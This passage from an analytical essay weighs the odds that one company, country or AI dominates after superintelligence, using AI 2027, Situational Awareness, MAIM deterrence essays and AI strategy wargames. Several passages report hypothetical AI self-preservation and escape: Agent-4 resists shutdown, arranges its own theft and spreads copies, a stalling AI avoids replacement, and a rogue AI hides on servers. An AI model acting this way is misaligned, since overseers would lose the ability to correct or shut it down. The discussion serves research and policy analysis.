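Kastner's scenario is a direct attempt at a coherent account of a corporate coup, which Scott Alexander said he couldn't come up with. Alexander, who rewrote *AI 2027* in a livelier style, thinks the chief executive would need help from staff who ought to notice the changes. In Kastner's scenario, the AI does the technical work, so nobody else has to know what the access is for. The coup still depends on those employees asking no questions, and on nobody comparing the models with earlier copies in the following months. If a company required several people to approve any change to its monitoring and had outsiders check the records, Alexander's objection would largely hold again.

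Kastner lists four assumptions:

- Developers can give AIs the goals they want.
- Nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has.
- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The chief executive wants power enough to take it.

He concedes that the first two are in tension, because it is hard to instil a goal without being able to tell whether it is there. The third matters most here. If several teams stay close together, he writes, it is harder for any one of them to act against the government and the rest of society.

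The team members' guesses range from 2% to 20%, a tenfold disagreement. Kastner adds that the probability would be higher if it included a group of people seizing power. The guesses also assume that no AI takes over. If the chance of an AI takeover were 50%, the overall chance of a dictator would be 1% using the lowest guess and 10% using the highest.

The figures are for the chance that a chief executive takes power by any route. Kastner calls his story one of a few that seem about equally likely to him. If there were four such stories and they covered every route, a 20% chance of a dictator would mean a chance of about 5% for his story.

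Kokotajlo has also described the danger without giving a probability. In the interview, he says the values of "one to 10 minds" would direct everything the AIs do, presumably counting all copies of one model as a single mind. This is compatible with both unipolar and multipolar outcomes, because one mind would be close to a singleton while ten could be rivals.

### Scenarios with several contenders

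*AI 2027 response* criticises the original scenario for focusing mainly on a race between OpenBrain and DeepCent, when companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta would probably remain important. It adds that these companies' political influence would make it harder for the government to merge them into one project. Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this difficulty in a footnote. They expect a "political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resist, and suggest winning them over with a place in the new project, as happens in the slowdown ending.

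The same critic doubts that Agent-4 would build a successor it couldn't be sure of controlling. Agent-4 might stall instead to avoid being replaced. If so, the research multiplier would stop rising somewhere around 50, and companies several months behind would have time to catch up. The critic also finds a bargain between the American and Chinese AIs implausible when one is so much stronger. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a way to enforce such a bargain. Both countries gradually replace their chips with ones that run only the joint AI, so a side that broke the agreement would have to fight part of its own infrastructure. This deals with the lack of trust but doesn't explain why the stronger AI would agree to share.

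By early 2026, the AI Futures Project had largely accepted that there might be several front-runners. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* opens with the observation that a few companies seem to be competing for the lead and may continue to do so through 2027. In the scenario, two American companies, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, start 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain, and DeepCent starts it more than six months behind.

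OpenBrain's lead still grows during the summer, and its rivals respond by merging. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself in case OpenBrain shuts it down, then forms an alliance with DeepCent's AI. In October the president orders OpenBrain to stop running Agent-4, and in November the United States falls behind China for the first time. The president has most of OpenBrain's computing power sold to Elaris. Agent-4 spreads copies of itself around the world and offers to help dozens of governments.

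The company that was ahead in September has lost its best model and most of its computers by November. It lost its position through theft, a merger and two decisions by the president, and no rival overtook it through better research alone. The formula for how a lead grows doesn't include any of these events.

The closer race may not be the only cause of this outcome, because the new scenario also changes a second major assumption and several smaller ones. The second major change is that Agent-4 now resists being shut down. If Agent-4 had resisted in the original scenario, OpenBrain might have lost its position there too. To separate the two effects, the team would need a version with close rivals and an Agent-4 that lets itself be shut down.

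*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, covers a much wider range, with five scenarios that run from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. In one scenario, investors lose confidence in huge data centres, European countries increase their spending, and a European company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders within the year. That would make three contenders, a possibility that hardly appears in *AI 2027*, where Europe never has a competitive model.

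CFG chose its scenarios "not only for plausibility" but to give policymakers varied starting points, so counting them doesn't give a probability. If one of the five ended with a single dominant actor, that wouldn't make the chance of dominance 20%, because CFG would have wanted to include such a case whether it thought the probability was 2% or 60%. The same applies to RAND's eight scenarios on AGI and the rise and fall of nations.

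Kokotajlo's team published another scenario in 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the team thinks should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which many people gain a share of the technology's power. The economy still roughly doubles every year. The scenario is a recommendation, so it doesn't mean the team has become more optimistic. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo".

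Under the plan, several companies in several countries would advance together, over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. A six-month lead would then give the front-runner less power, because it would be only a twentieth of the transition. A limit on how fast AI may improve itself would also slow the growth of any lead. The plan works only if both governments comply, since a country that secretly let its research speed up tenfold would gain nine months of ordinary progress on the other every month.

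## National-project and deterrence essays

*AI 2040: Plan A* depends on an agreement between the United States and China. Some other writers think the United States should try to win a race for superintelligence, while others think its rivals would sabotage it if it tried. These writers argue for policies and seldom state the odds that one country will dominate, but readers can infer how likely each step of an argument must be for its conclusion to hold.

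### Two years or two months

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to be about two years ahead of China when they build superintelligence, but fears they will be only two months ahead. He argues that a longer lead would leave time for safety. A government might want to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its AIs were under control, which would reduce a two-year lead to 18 months but put a government with a two-month lead four months behind.

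He also argues that a lead of "a year or two or three" could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. By his account, the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000.

He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, a little over ten times the normal speed. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two to three years would open a gap as wide as the one in the Gulf War. Opening the same gap with a one-year lead would require 20 to 30 times the normal speed, and with a two-month lead, 120 to 180 times (all inferred). He thinks a lead of months could also be decisive, but only in a very fast intelligence explosion, in which the first superintelligences might shut down older militaries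 by hacking before anyone had built new weapons.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out the hardest obstacle, nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably be decisive even against a nuclear power. He argues that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage the weapons, and missile defences could stop any that were still launched. For missile defence, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99%.

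Stopping 99% of 300 nuclear missiles would not be good enough, because three warheads would still get through. If a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each missile independently, the chance that it stops all 300 is about 5%. Raising that to 90% would require a 99.96% chance of stopping each missile (inferred). The failures might not be independent, though. A way of disabling every weapon remotely, which Aschenbrenner also considers possible, would probably either work on nearly all of them or fail on nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

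### What American dominance requires

Aschenbrenner doesn't set out his argument as a list of premises or give a probability for any of them. For the United States to gain a decisive advantage in the way he describes, six things have to happen:

1. Someone builds superintelligence by about 2030.
2. An American-led project gets there first, with a long enough lead.
3. China doesn't steal the model or the methods behind it.
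4. No rival disables the project before it is finished.
5. The lead is enough to overcome nuclear deterrence.
6. The government keeps control of the AI.

If each premise is as likely as the others, given that the earlier ones hold, the required probabilities are as follows.

| Chance of American dominance | Probability needed for each of the six premises (inferred) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 25% | 79% |
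| 50% | 89% |
| 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 98% |

Each extra premise lowers the result, just as each extra detail makes a scenario less likely, so having six premises shouldn't count against him. Several of the premises also depend on the same facts. For example, a government that had locked down its laboratories would be better protected from both theft and sabotage.

Aschenbrenner himself thought the third premise was weak. In June 2024 he warned that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security, a period that has now passed. He expected the government to solve the problem by taking charge. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the leading labs will "voluntarily" merge into a national project by 2027 or 2028 and that Congress will spend trillions on chips and power. The deadline for the project has not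 yet passed, but Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds these political forecasts less convincing than the ones about computing and energy, and points out that export controls have become looser.

Aschenbrenner could support a national project without thinking American dominance is likely. Suppose the project would lower the chance of Chinese dominance from 20% to 5% and otherwise leave the two countries evenly matched. He would presumably still want it, although the chance of American dominance would be zero. His confidence in the policy is therefore poor evidence of the odds of dominance he would give. He also had a financial interest in the thesis, since he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on it, according to Lawfare.

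### Calls for a project, and the leads they assume

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal in its 2024 report, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation does not specify a lead or a probability of success. It also concerns AGI, while Aschenbrenner's claims are about superintelligence, so an argument from the Commission's programme to American dominance must also assume that whoever reaches AGI first will reach superintelligence first.

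President Trump made a stronger claim in September 2026. He wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of everyone and would stay there. If he meant it literally, the chance that some country dominates is close to the chance that AI has a winner, which he did not estimate.

Anthropic's essay on 2028 describes two possible American leads over China. In the first, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead, as Anthropic wants, and the lead is growing, so China doesn't get the capabilities that American labs release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are only "a few months behind". Anthropic wants to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. The House passed a bill to do this by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate hadn't passed it when the essay came out in May.

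| Source | Lead | Expected effect | Equivalent at ten times normal speed (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, hoped for | 2 years | "Complete dominance" | 20 years |
| Situational Awareness, feared | 2 months | No time for safety; perhaps decisive in a very fast explosion | 20 months |
| Anthropic, first scenario | 12 to 24 months | Democracies set the rules for AI | 10 to 20 years |
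| Anthropic, second scenario | A few months | China can compete, and may gain more by adopting AI faster | 2.5 years, if the lead is 3 months |
| US-China Commission | None given | None given | – |

Anthropic's first scenario includes about the same lead as Aschenbrenner's hopeful case but a much weaker result. American AI runs most of the world economy and deters aggression, but the United States still has to bargain with China. The two essays seem to differ over what a two-year lead can do. Accepting Anthropic's estimate of the lead doesn't commit a forecaster to any particular probability of dominance.

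### Accepting the premise and rejecting the race

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume for the sake of argument that Aschenbrenner is right about the military value of superintelligence, and conclude that racing to build it is a mistake. If the first country to build it could defeat all the others, every nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its own survival and have a reason to attack the project before it is finished.

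Espionage would not make the project safe. If Chinese spies can get in, China keeps pace and nobody gains a decisive lead. If they can't, China may attack instead. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out, and think that each is unlikely or undermines the case for racing:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no race to win.
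- The United States might hide its progress. It would have to conceal the project's energy use, supply chains and staff.
- China might expect to win and therefore see no need to attack. The race would then be very close, leaving no time for safety.

A country that gets past the danger of war must still keep control of its AI, and then prevent whoever runs the AI from taking over the country. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the chance of getting past any of these three barriers. If a country had a 70% chance at each, it would have a 34% chance of getting past all three, and a 50% chance of getting past all three would require 79% at each (inferred).

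The third barrier doesn't stop a country from dominating. With the same 70% figures, the United States would dominate in 49% of cases. It would remain a democracy in 34%, and in the other 15% a few Americans would dominate both their own country and the world. An estimate of "American dominance" would normally include that 15%, even though Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting the United States to win would no longer apply.

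### Why rivals might prevent a monopoly

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang go further than Katzke and Futerman and treat sabotage as the normal state of affairs. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would wait for a rival to finish a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

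Such a power could start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run to make the finished model mediocre. It could then attack a data centre's cooling or power supply over the internet, bomb the building, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Because sabotage is fairly easy, they expect fear of it to discourage any country from seeking a monopoly.

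None of the essay's numbers is a probability of dominance. Ten thousand copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, might fit a decade of AI progress into a year. Building a data centre deep underground might take three to five times as long as building a normal one. The essay gives its odds in words. It describes losing control of a full-speed intelligence explosion as "highly likely and the default", and the typical result of a superintelligence Manhattan Project as "extreme escalation".

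If "highly likely" means at least 70% and rivals stop at least 80% of attempts, a country would gain a monopoly and keep control of its AI in at most 6% of attempts (0.2 × 0.3, inferred). The true figure could be several times higher if the essay overestimates either danger.

Sabotage also has to keep working. If one country tried every year and its rivals had a 90% chance of stopping it each time, they would have only a 35% chance of stopping it ten years in a row. To raise that to 90%, they would need a 99% chance each year (both inferred). Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They think it would give countries a reason to accept inspections, so their case against a lasting monopoly depends partly on the agreements that would follow.

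### Delaney's odds

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is one of the few critics to put a probability on each premise. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the case in which the United States leads and China has to respond:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70%.
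2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months: about 60%.
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war: about 60%.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but the multiplication doesn't require independence, because each probability is already conditional on the earlier premises. The chance of deterrence would reach 50% if each premise were about 79% likely (inferred).

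The other 75% includes futures in which China is not afraid because an American superintelligence would give no decisive advantage, so it is not the probability that the United States dominates. The next table divides Delaney's odds into four outcomes and adds an invented chance of American dominance for each.

| Outcome | Probability (inferred from Delaney's odds) | Chance of American dominance (invented) | Contribution |
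|---|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| China expects to, but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 28% | 40% | 11% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States carries on | 17% | 20% | 3% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% | 0% | 0% |

The total probability of American dominance is about 18%. It would be 31% if China never sabotaged anything, and 6% if each of Delaney's premises were 90% likely. With these invented chances, someone who firmly believes in deterrence should think American dominance about a fifth as likely as someone who dismisses deterrence should.

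Delaney's 25% may underestimate the chance that deterrence works. His second premise requires China to act, but he acknowledges that the United States might not race simply because it expected an attack. He also leaves Russia out of the calculation, though he thinks it may have more reason to attack because it can't compete in AI. If Russia shared China's fears and had an independent 40% chance of causing such a delay, the chance that at least one of them would cause it would rise from 60% to 76%, and the overall estimate from 25% to 32% (inferred).

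On the other hand, a six-month delay doesn't always prevent a monopoly. It would wipe out a lead of six months, but a country two years ahead would still be 18 months ahead.

### Detection, reach and escalation

Deterrence fails if nobody notices the project in time. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the proposal depends on AI reaching a level that outsiders can detect and at which they can still prevent superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress reliably than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit.

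How much this matters depends on the length of takeoff. Suppose the leader needs six months to go from automating its research to having a decisive advantage. If China takes three months to be sure of what is happening and two more to decide and strike, it attacks a month before the leader gains that advantage. If each step takes a month longer, the attack comes a month too late.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that spying on AI companies is easy. They think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most of them, and satellites could see a large desert compound. Delaney also expects takeoff to last long enough for China to notice. He worries more that influential people in China doubt today's methods can lead to superintelligence, so they might see the evidence and misread it. If China can see everything, though, it can probably steal the model too, and it might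 prefer to copy the project rather than attack it. Copying it would also prevent a monopoly, unless China lacked the computing power to use what it had stolen.

Even if China detects the project, it may not be able to sabotage enough of it. The United States could bury its data centres or spread training over many sites. If it used five sites and China had an independent 80% chance of disabling each, China would have a 33% chance of disabling all five (inferred), though losing three or four might be enough to end the project's lead. Defenders of deterrence answer that a buried supercomputer would be slow and expensive to build, hard to cool and vulnerable to saboteurs during construction. Delaney adds that China could claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model, and the United States might then be afraid to use the model in its weapons.

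Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missiles. Delaney lists weaker security among the policies a supporter of deterrence might favour, so that rivals can watch each other's projects and disable them without bombs. Supporters of a national project want stronger security. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, devote chapters to protecting chips, power supplies, staff and software before they discuss the project's objective.

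The third objection is that China might not dare to attack. An attack on American soil could start a nuclear war, and no agreed line separates an acceptable AI project from an intolerable one. The United States could add computing power a little at a time and never give China an obvious moment to strike. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know which incursion would cause NATO to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would. China could also start with small cyberattacks and gradually show what it would not accept.

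In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer critics by arguing that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for instance. Their argument supports the claim that a rival would be afraid, but the rival will act only if it fears superintelligence more than nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the threat of sabotage as a possible default, with "considerable uncertainty" about how likely or stable it would be.

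### The same estimate, opposite policies

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how two people can agree about American dominance and disagree about what to do. In their hypothetical, the United States is about to build a superintelligence that would give it a decisive advantage. If it builds, it has a 90% chance of keeping control and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds one instead, which ends in either catastrophe or Chinese dominance. A government that considers catastrophe and Chinese dominance equally bad should build, because a 10% risk is lower than a 20% risk.

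Another adviser might accept the 90% and the 10% but think that an agreement with inspections would lower the chance of China building a superintelligence from 20% to 5%. She should recommend holding back, because 5% is less than 10%. The two advisers would agree on how likely the United States was to dominate after building a superintelligence. To estimate how likely it was to dominate at all, each would first have to predict which adviser the government would follow.

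Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree mainly about treaties. He thinks a country could break an agreement too easily, since a secret programme might give it a decisive lead within months. Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary uses of AI, and that both countries would prefer an agreement if each trusted the other to keep it.

They illustrate this with a game in which each country either races or holds back. If both hold back, each scores 10, and if both race, each scores 1. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their explanation.) With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same (inferred). If racing alone scored 12 instead, a country should race whatever the other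 did. They score racing alone at only 2 because they think even a lone racer risks war, losing control of its AI and losing its democracy. Someone who agreed with them about the odds of winning could therefore still reach Aschenbrenner's conclusion by valuing victory more highly.

Recent academic work has mostly favoured restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Rendall and colleagues add that China doesn't yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, so an American race might provoke it to compete. If so, the 20% chance that China builds a superintelligence in the example above would depend on what the United States had already done. An early American offer to hold back might lower that chance, while several years of racing might raise it to 50%, and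 even the cautious adviser could then find it hard to argue for stopping.

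## How often strategy games end with one winner

Aschenbrenner and his critics have to guess how governments would behave late in an AI race. In a tabletop exercise, people play the governments, companies and sometimes the AIs, and a facilitator decides the results of their moves. Groups have played through an AI race this way dozens of times, but nobody seems to have published a count of the games that ended with one dominant actor. The largest study covers 43 games but describes their endings with words such as "often" and "not frequent" rather than counts.

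### A turn of Intelligence Rising

The game in that study is Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, helped to design. Three of them ran the 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. There are usually four teams, and a game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*. Two teams play the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years and goes roughly like this:

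1. The teams negotiate with each other.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions. These can be anything the players think of, such as a blockade of Taiwan or a recruitment drive for researchers.
3. Each team divides its research effort among projects on a technology tree, a chart of which discoveries lead to which others.
4. All the teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. They can keep their policy actions or their research secret.
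5. The facilitator works out all the results together, sometimes by rolling dice. A team's chances depend on its budget and its scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power.

The technology tree has four levels. The top level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be an AGI that pursues its own goals or a collection of AI services that are together as capable. When a team deploys it, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe. Each team has its own victory conditions, and under some conditions everybody loses.

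If several teams deploy their AIs, a separate roll decides whether each one is safe, and the story ends badly if any of them is unsafe. If each AI has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one AI, 49% with two and 34% with three. A game with several winners is therefore more likely to end in disaster than a game with one, and the disaster might leave one AI in charge of everything.

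### What happened in the 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the usual ending as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". More than one team often reaches the top of the technology tree on the final turn. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacks the leader to stop it from reaching the top. For instance, China and Tencent might launch a joint cyber operation to halt Alphabet's research or steal the results.

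A game can also end before anyone reaches the top level if one side gains a decisive strategic advantage through cyber power, though the facilitators say this is "not frequent". In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to build the AI jointly, but usually at least one team broke the agreement.

The study gives rough frequencies for some other outcomes, but not for games with one winner. China invaded Taiwan over computer chips in around a third of the most recent games. No team in any game delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of safety worries, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost all of them. The study's appendix lists each game's date, facilitator, location and type of client, and whether the client paid, but not how the game ended.

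Some games did end with a single winner. The facilitators discuss games in which China "wins" the race, and say that the players in these games had often also reduced the safety risks as far as possible. But the number of games with a single winner could be small or quite large. If several teams tied in 40% of games, which could be described as "often", the other 60% could include victories for one team, wars, agreements and games in which nobody built the most advanced AI.

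Even with a list of how every game ended, someone would have to decide what counts as one winner. The Chinese government and the Chinese company usually play almost as a single team. If both build the most advanced AI on the last turn, the game has two winning teams from one country. The US government often forms a partnership with a company. The company keeps the final decision on deployment, and the government keeps the military power. One person might record a win by this partnership as a victory for the company, and another might record it as a victory for the United States.

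### How the rules make ties more likely

The two-year turns in Intelligence Rising can hide a large lead. A team that would have finished in January of a turn's first year ties with one that would have finished in November of its second. If the leader is equally likely to finish at any point in a turn, a rival six months behind would finish in the same turn 75% of the time, and a rival 18 months behind 25% of the time. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or more could be decisive, so some of the game's ties might be victories for one country if the turns were shorter.

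Shared research also narrows the gap between teams. If one team publishes a breakthrough, all the others can build on it. The facilitator can announce a breakthrough as an independent discovery, and several companies may then put their research effort into the final step at the same time. Theft also narrows the gap, because late in the game one side often leads in AI research while the other leads in cyber power and can steal what it needs on the final turn.

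Play in Intelligence Rising stops at deployment, just when a small lead might start to matter. The facilitator narrates what happens next, and the teams don't play through the following years. In *AI 2027*, a lead of a few months grows because the front-runner uses its AI to speed up its research. A tie on the game's last turn means several actors built the technology at about the same time. Metaculus users, by contrast, were asked whether a company would be dominant five years after AGI, by which time one of those actors might have defeated the others.

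The last turn may also encourage attacks. A team about to lose has little reason to hold back, since the players won't have to live through the war they start. A government would have to consider retaliation and its own survival. The facilitators still became more worried about such attacks after the games. They think a state that is behind would probably feel justified in attacking, because it could see a rival's AI as a threat to its existence. The games make that reasoning easy to imagine, but "quite a few games" is poor evidence of how often governments would act on it.

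### Designers, facilitators and players

The designers built some of the results into the game. They wrote the rules so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and companies did outpace governments in most games. They also made AI progress faster than they expected, to show players that it could surprise them, although they now think the faster pace was closer to the truth. These choices are reasonable for a teaching game. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge says on its page, CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, that the game is meant to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions.

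The rules can also affect which country wins. An American team that tries to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. The Chinese team can usually nationalise its company easily, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say often gives China an advantage. If the designers have overestimated how hard nationalisation would be in the United States, the games will produce too many Chinese victories.

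Much of what happens in a game depends on the facilitator's judgement, because players can attempt almost anything. The three facilitators sometimes differed over how to rule on a nationalisation or on how safe an AI was. They also compared notes regularly, so their impressions aren't independent. All three helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

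Most of the players were Europeans or Americans with an interest in AI. At least 39 of the games included someone who worked on AI development or governance, or was training to. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many members of that movement worry about AI risk. American and European players were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, but the facilitators doubt that this made their portrayals of Western leaders more accurate.

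Players' expectations matter most when the games are used to estimate the chance that a company dominates. The facilitators report that players frequently resisted the idea of one company becoming rich enough to "capture the future". Players who find an outcome absurd probably won't try to bring it about, so it will be rare in the games however likely it is in reality. The resistance may be sensible, since governments can restrain companies. The facilitators suspect it may also be a failure of imagination, and point to the power of the East India Company in the 1700s.

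Finally, facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game describing its main events, including the ending, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, they relied on memory and some reports to clients. If three of the 17 forms described a single winner, the share among those games would be 18%. The share for all 43 could be anywhere from 7% to 67%, depending on whether none or all of the other 26 games also ended with a single winner.

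### The AI Futures Project's games

The *AI 2027* team ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing the scenario and has run more since. It doesn't appear to have published a tally of how they ended. A complete tally would be hard to compile now, because AI Futures Project's *About Us* also invites other people to run the exercise. *AGI animals wargame* describes how a group called Sentient Futures ran it once unchanged, then rewrote it to include animal advocates and meat producers.

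The exercise is more tightly scripted than Intelligence Rising in one respect. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game with about a dozen players in which AI improved at the pace set in *AI 2027*, whatever else the players did. Each round lasted half an hour and represented a few months. If a round represents three months, a rival six months behind the leader would always finish in a later round, and a rival two months behind would finish in the same round only a third of the time. The same race could therefore end in a tie in Intelligence Rising and a clear victory in this one.

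One player also takes the part of the AI. When Steven Adler played it, a dice roll decided the AI's values. His AI wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over doing what was right for humanity. The dice can strongly influence how often an AI ends up in control. Suppose a misaligned AI wins 80% of the games in which it appears. If the dice produce one in half of all games, misaligned AIs win 40% of games. If the organisers change the chance to one in four, misaligned AIs win 20%, even though nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

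Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence, so his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's would be. That should make it harder for the AI to win in a game than in the real world. But a generous facilitator could make it easier by letting the AI talk people into almost anything.

The AI researcher Thomas Kwa played in two of the exercises, with opposite results. In the first, the American leadership was competent and very worried about AI. It organised an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, where the organisers gave those qualities to China instead and China also regarded American dominance as unacceptable, the AIs won easily.

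Kwa's explanation is that China had much less to bargain with, because the United States had more computing power and more influence abroad. In the first game, China made a counterproposal to the American agreement, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the Chinese team could have played more aggressively, so bolder players might have produced a different ending from the same starting position. Kwa also doubted that AIs would be as persuasive in reality as they were in the games.

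Neither ending is easy to count as a single winner. "The humans won" refers to a successful international agreement, which is close to the opposite of one country dominating. "The AIs won" could mean one AI or many. The AI player in the second game controlled AIs with different instructions, and these often conflicted. At one point, the AIs running in OpenAI's data centres made up slightly more than half of all AIs, up from 20% at the start. The five largest factions together held around 90% of the computing power and money.

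Other players have described stranger games. In one, all the AIs were misaligned but refused to build superintelligences because they didn't expect to be able to control them. A critic of *AI 2027* thought its Agent-4 might do the same. In another game, an American AI refused to make AI more capable until people it trusted ran the companies, though it was willing to sabotage Chinese progress in the meantime.

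*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes the game that comes closest to a victory for one AI. An AI openly went rogue, and the players took a few months to shut down all the servers internationally. By then, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players didn't play out a takeover, but they counted the game as a loss because they largely agreed afterwards that this AI would outmanoeuvre everyone else and take over.

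The published accounts probably exaggerate how often games end surprisingly, because people are more likely to retell those games than ones that ended in an ordinary compromise, so the accounts can't replace a count of outcomes. They are better evidence that the same exercise can end in many different ways. Kwa's two games differed mainly in which government was cautious and competent, and that was enough to reverse the result.

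### Why RAND's exercises have no winner

In RAND's exercises on AGI, participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior American officials who meet to consider a crisis. Their staffs present courses of action, a simulated national security adviser guides the discussion, and the exercise ends with the group advising the president on what to do. All the participants are on the American side, so no opposing team can beat them.

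*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, according to intelligence reports, China has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for support. The exercise doesn't show whether either side gains from being first.

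Participants disagreed about whether AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage, and their advice depended on their view. Those who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who were more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The exercise shows how a belief about dominance could affect policy, but not whether the belief is correct.

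*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. They also thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the AI had spread so widely. Smith and colleagues listed the problems that came up and the missing capabilities, such as fast ways to trace an attack. Counting these ten runs as games with no winner would wrongly lower the share of games that end with one.

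### What a tally could show

Suppose the AI Futures Project had recorded 25 independent games and none had ended with a single winner. The chance of a single winner in each game could still be as high as about 11%, because at that rate 25 games in a row without one would happen about 5% of the time (0.887^25 ≈ 0.05). Statisticians call the 11% figure a 95% upper bound, and it falls slowly as the number of games grows.

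| Games played, none with a single winner | 95% upper bound on the chance per game |
|---|---|
| 17, the number of Intelligence Rising games with a form | 16% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 43, all the games in the study | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |

These results are hypothetical, since nobody has reported that any of these games ended without a single winner. Even if none of the 43 games had ended with one winner, the true rate could still be 5%, the figure that Metaculus users gave for a dominant company. If five of 25 games had ended with one winner, the rate could plausibly be anything from 7% to 41%.

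The games may not be independent, because the same few people run many of them, some players take part more than once, and all the games start from a similar scenario. That would make the bounds wider still. If 25 such games contained only as much information as ten independent ones, the upper bound would be 26% instead of 11%.

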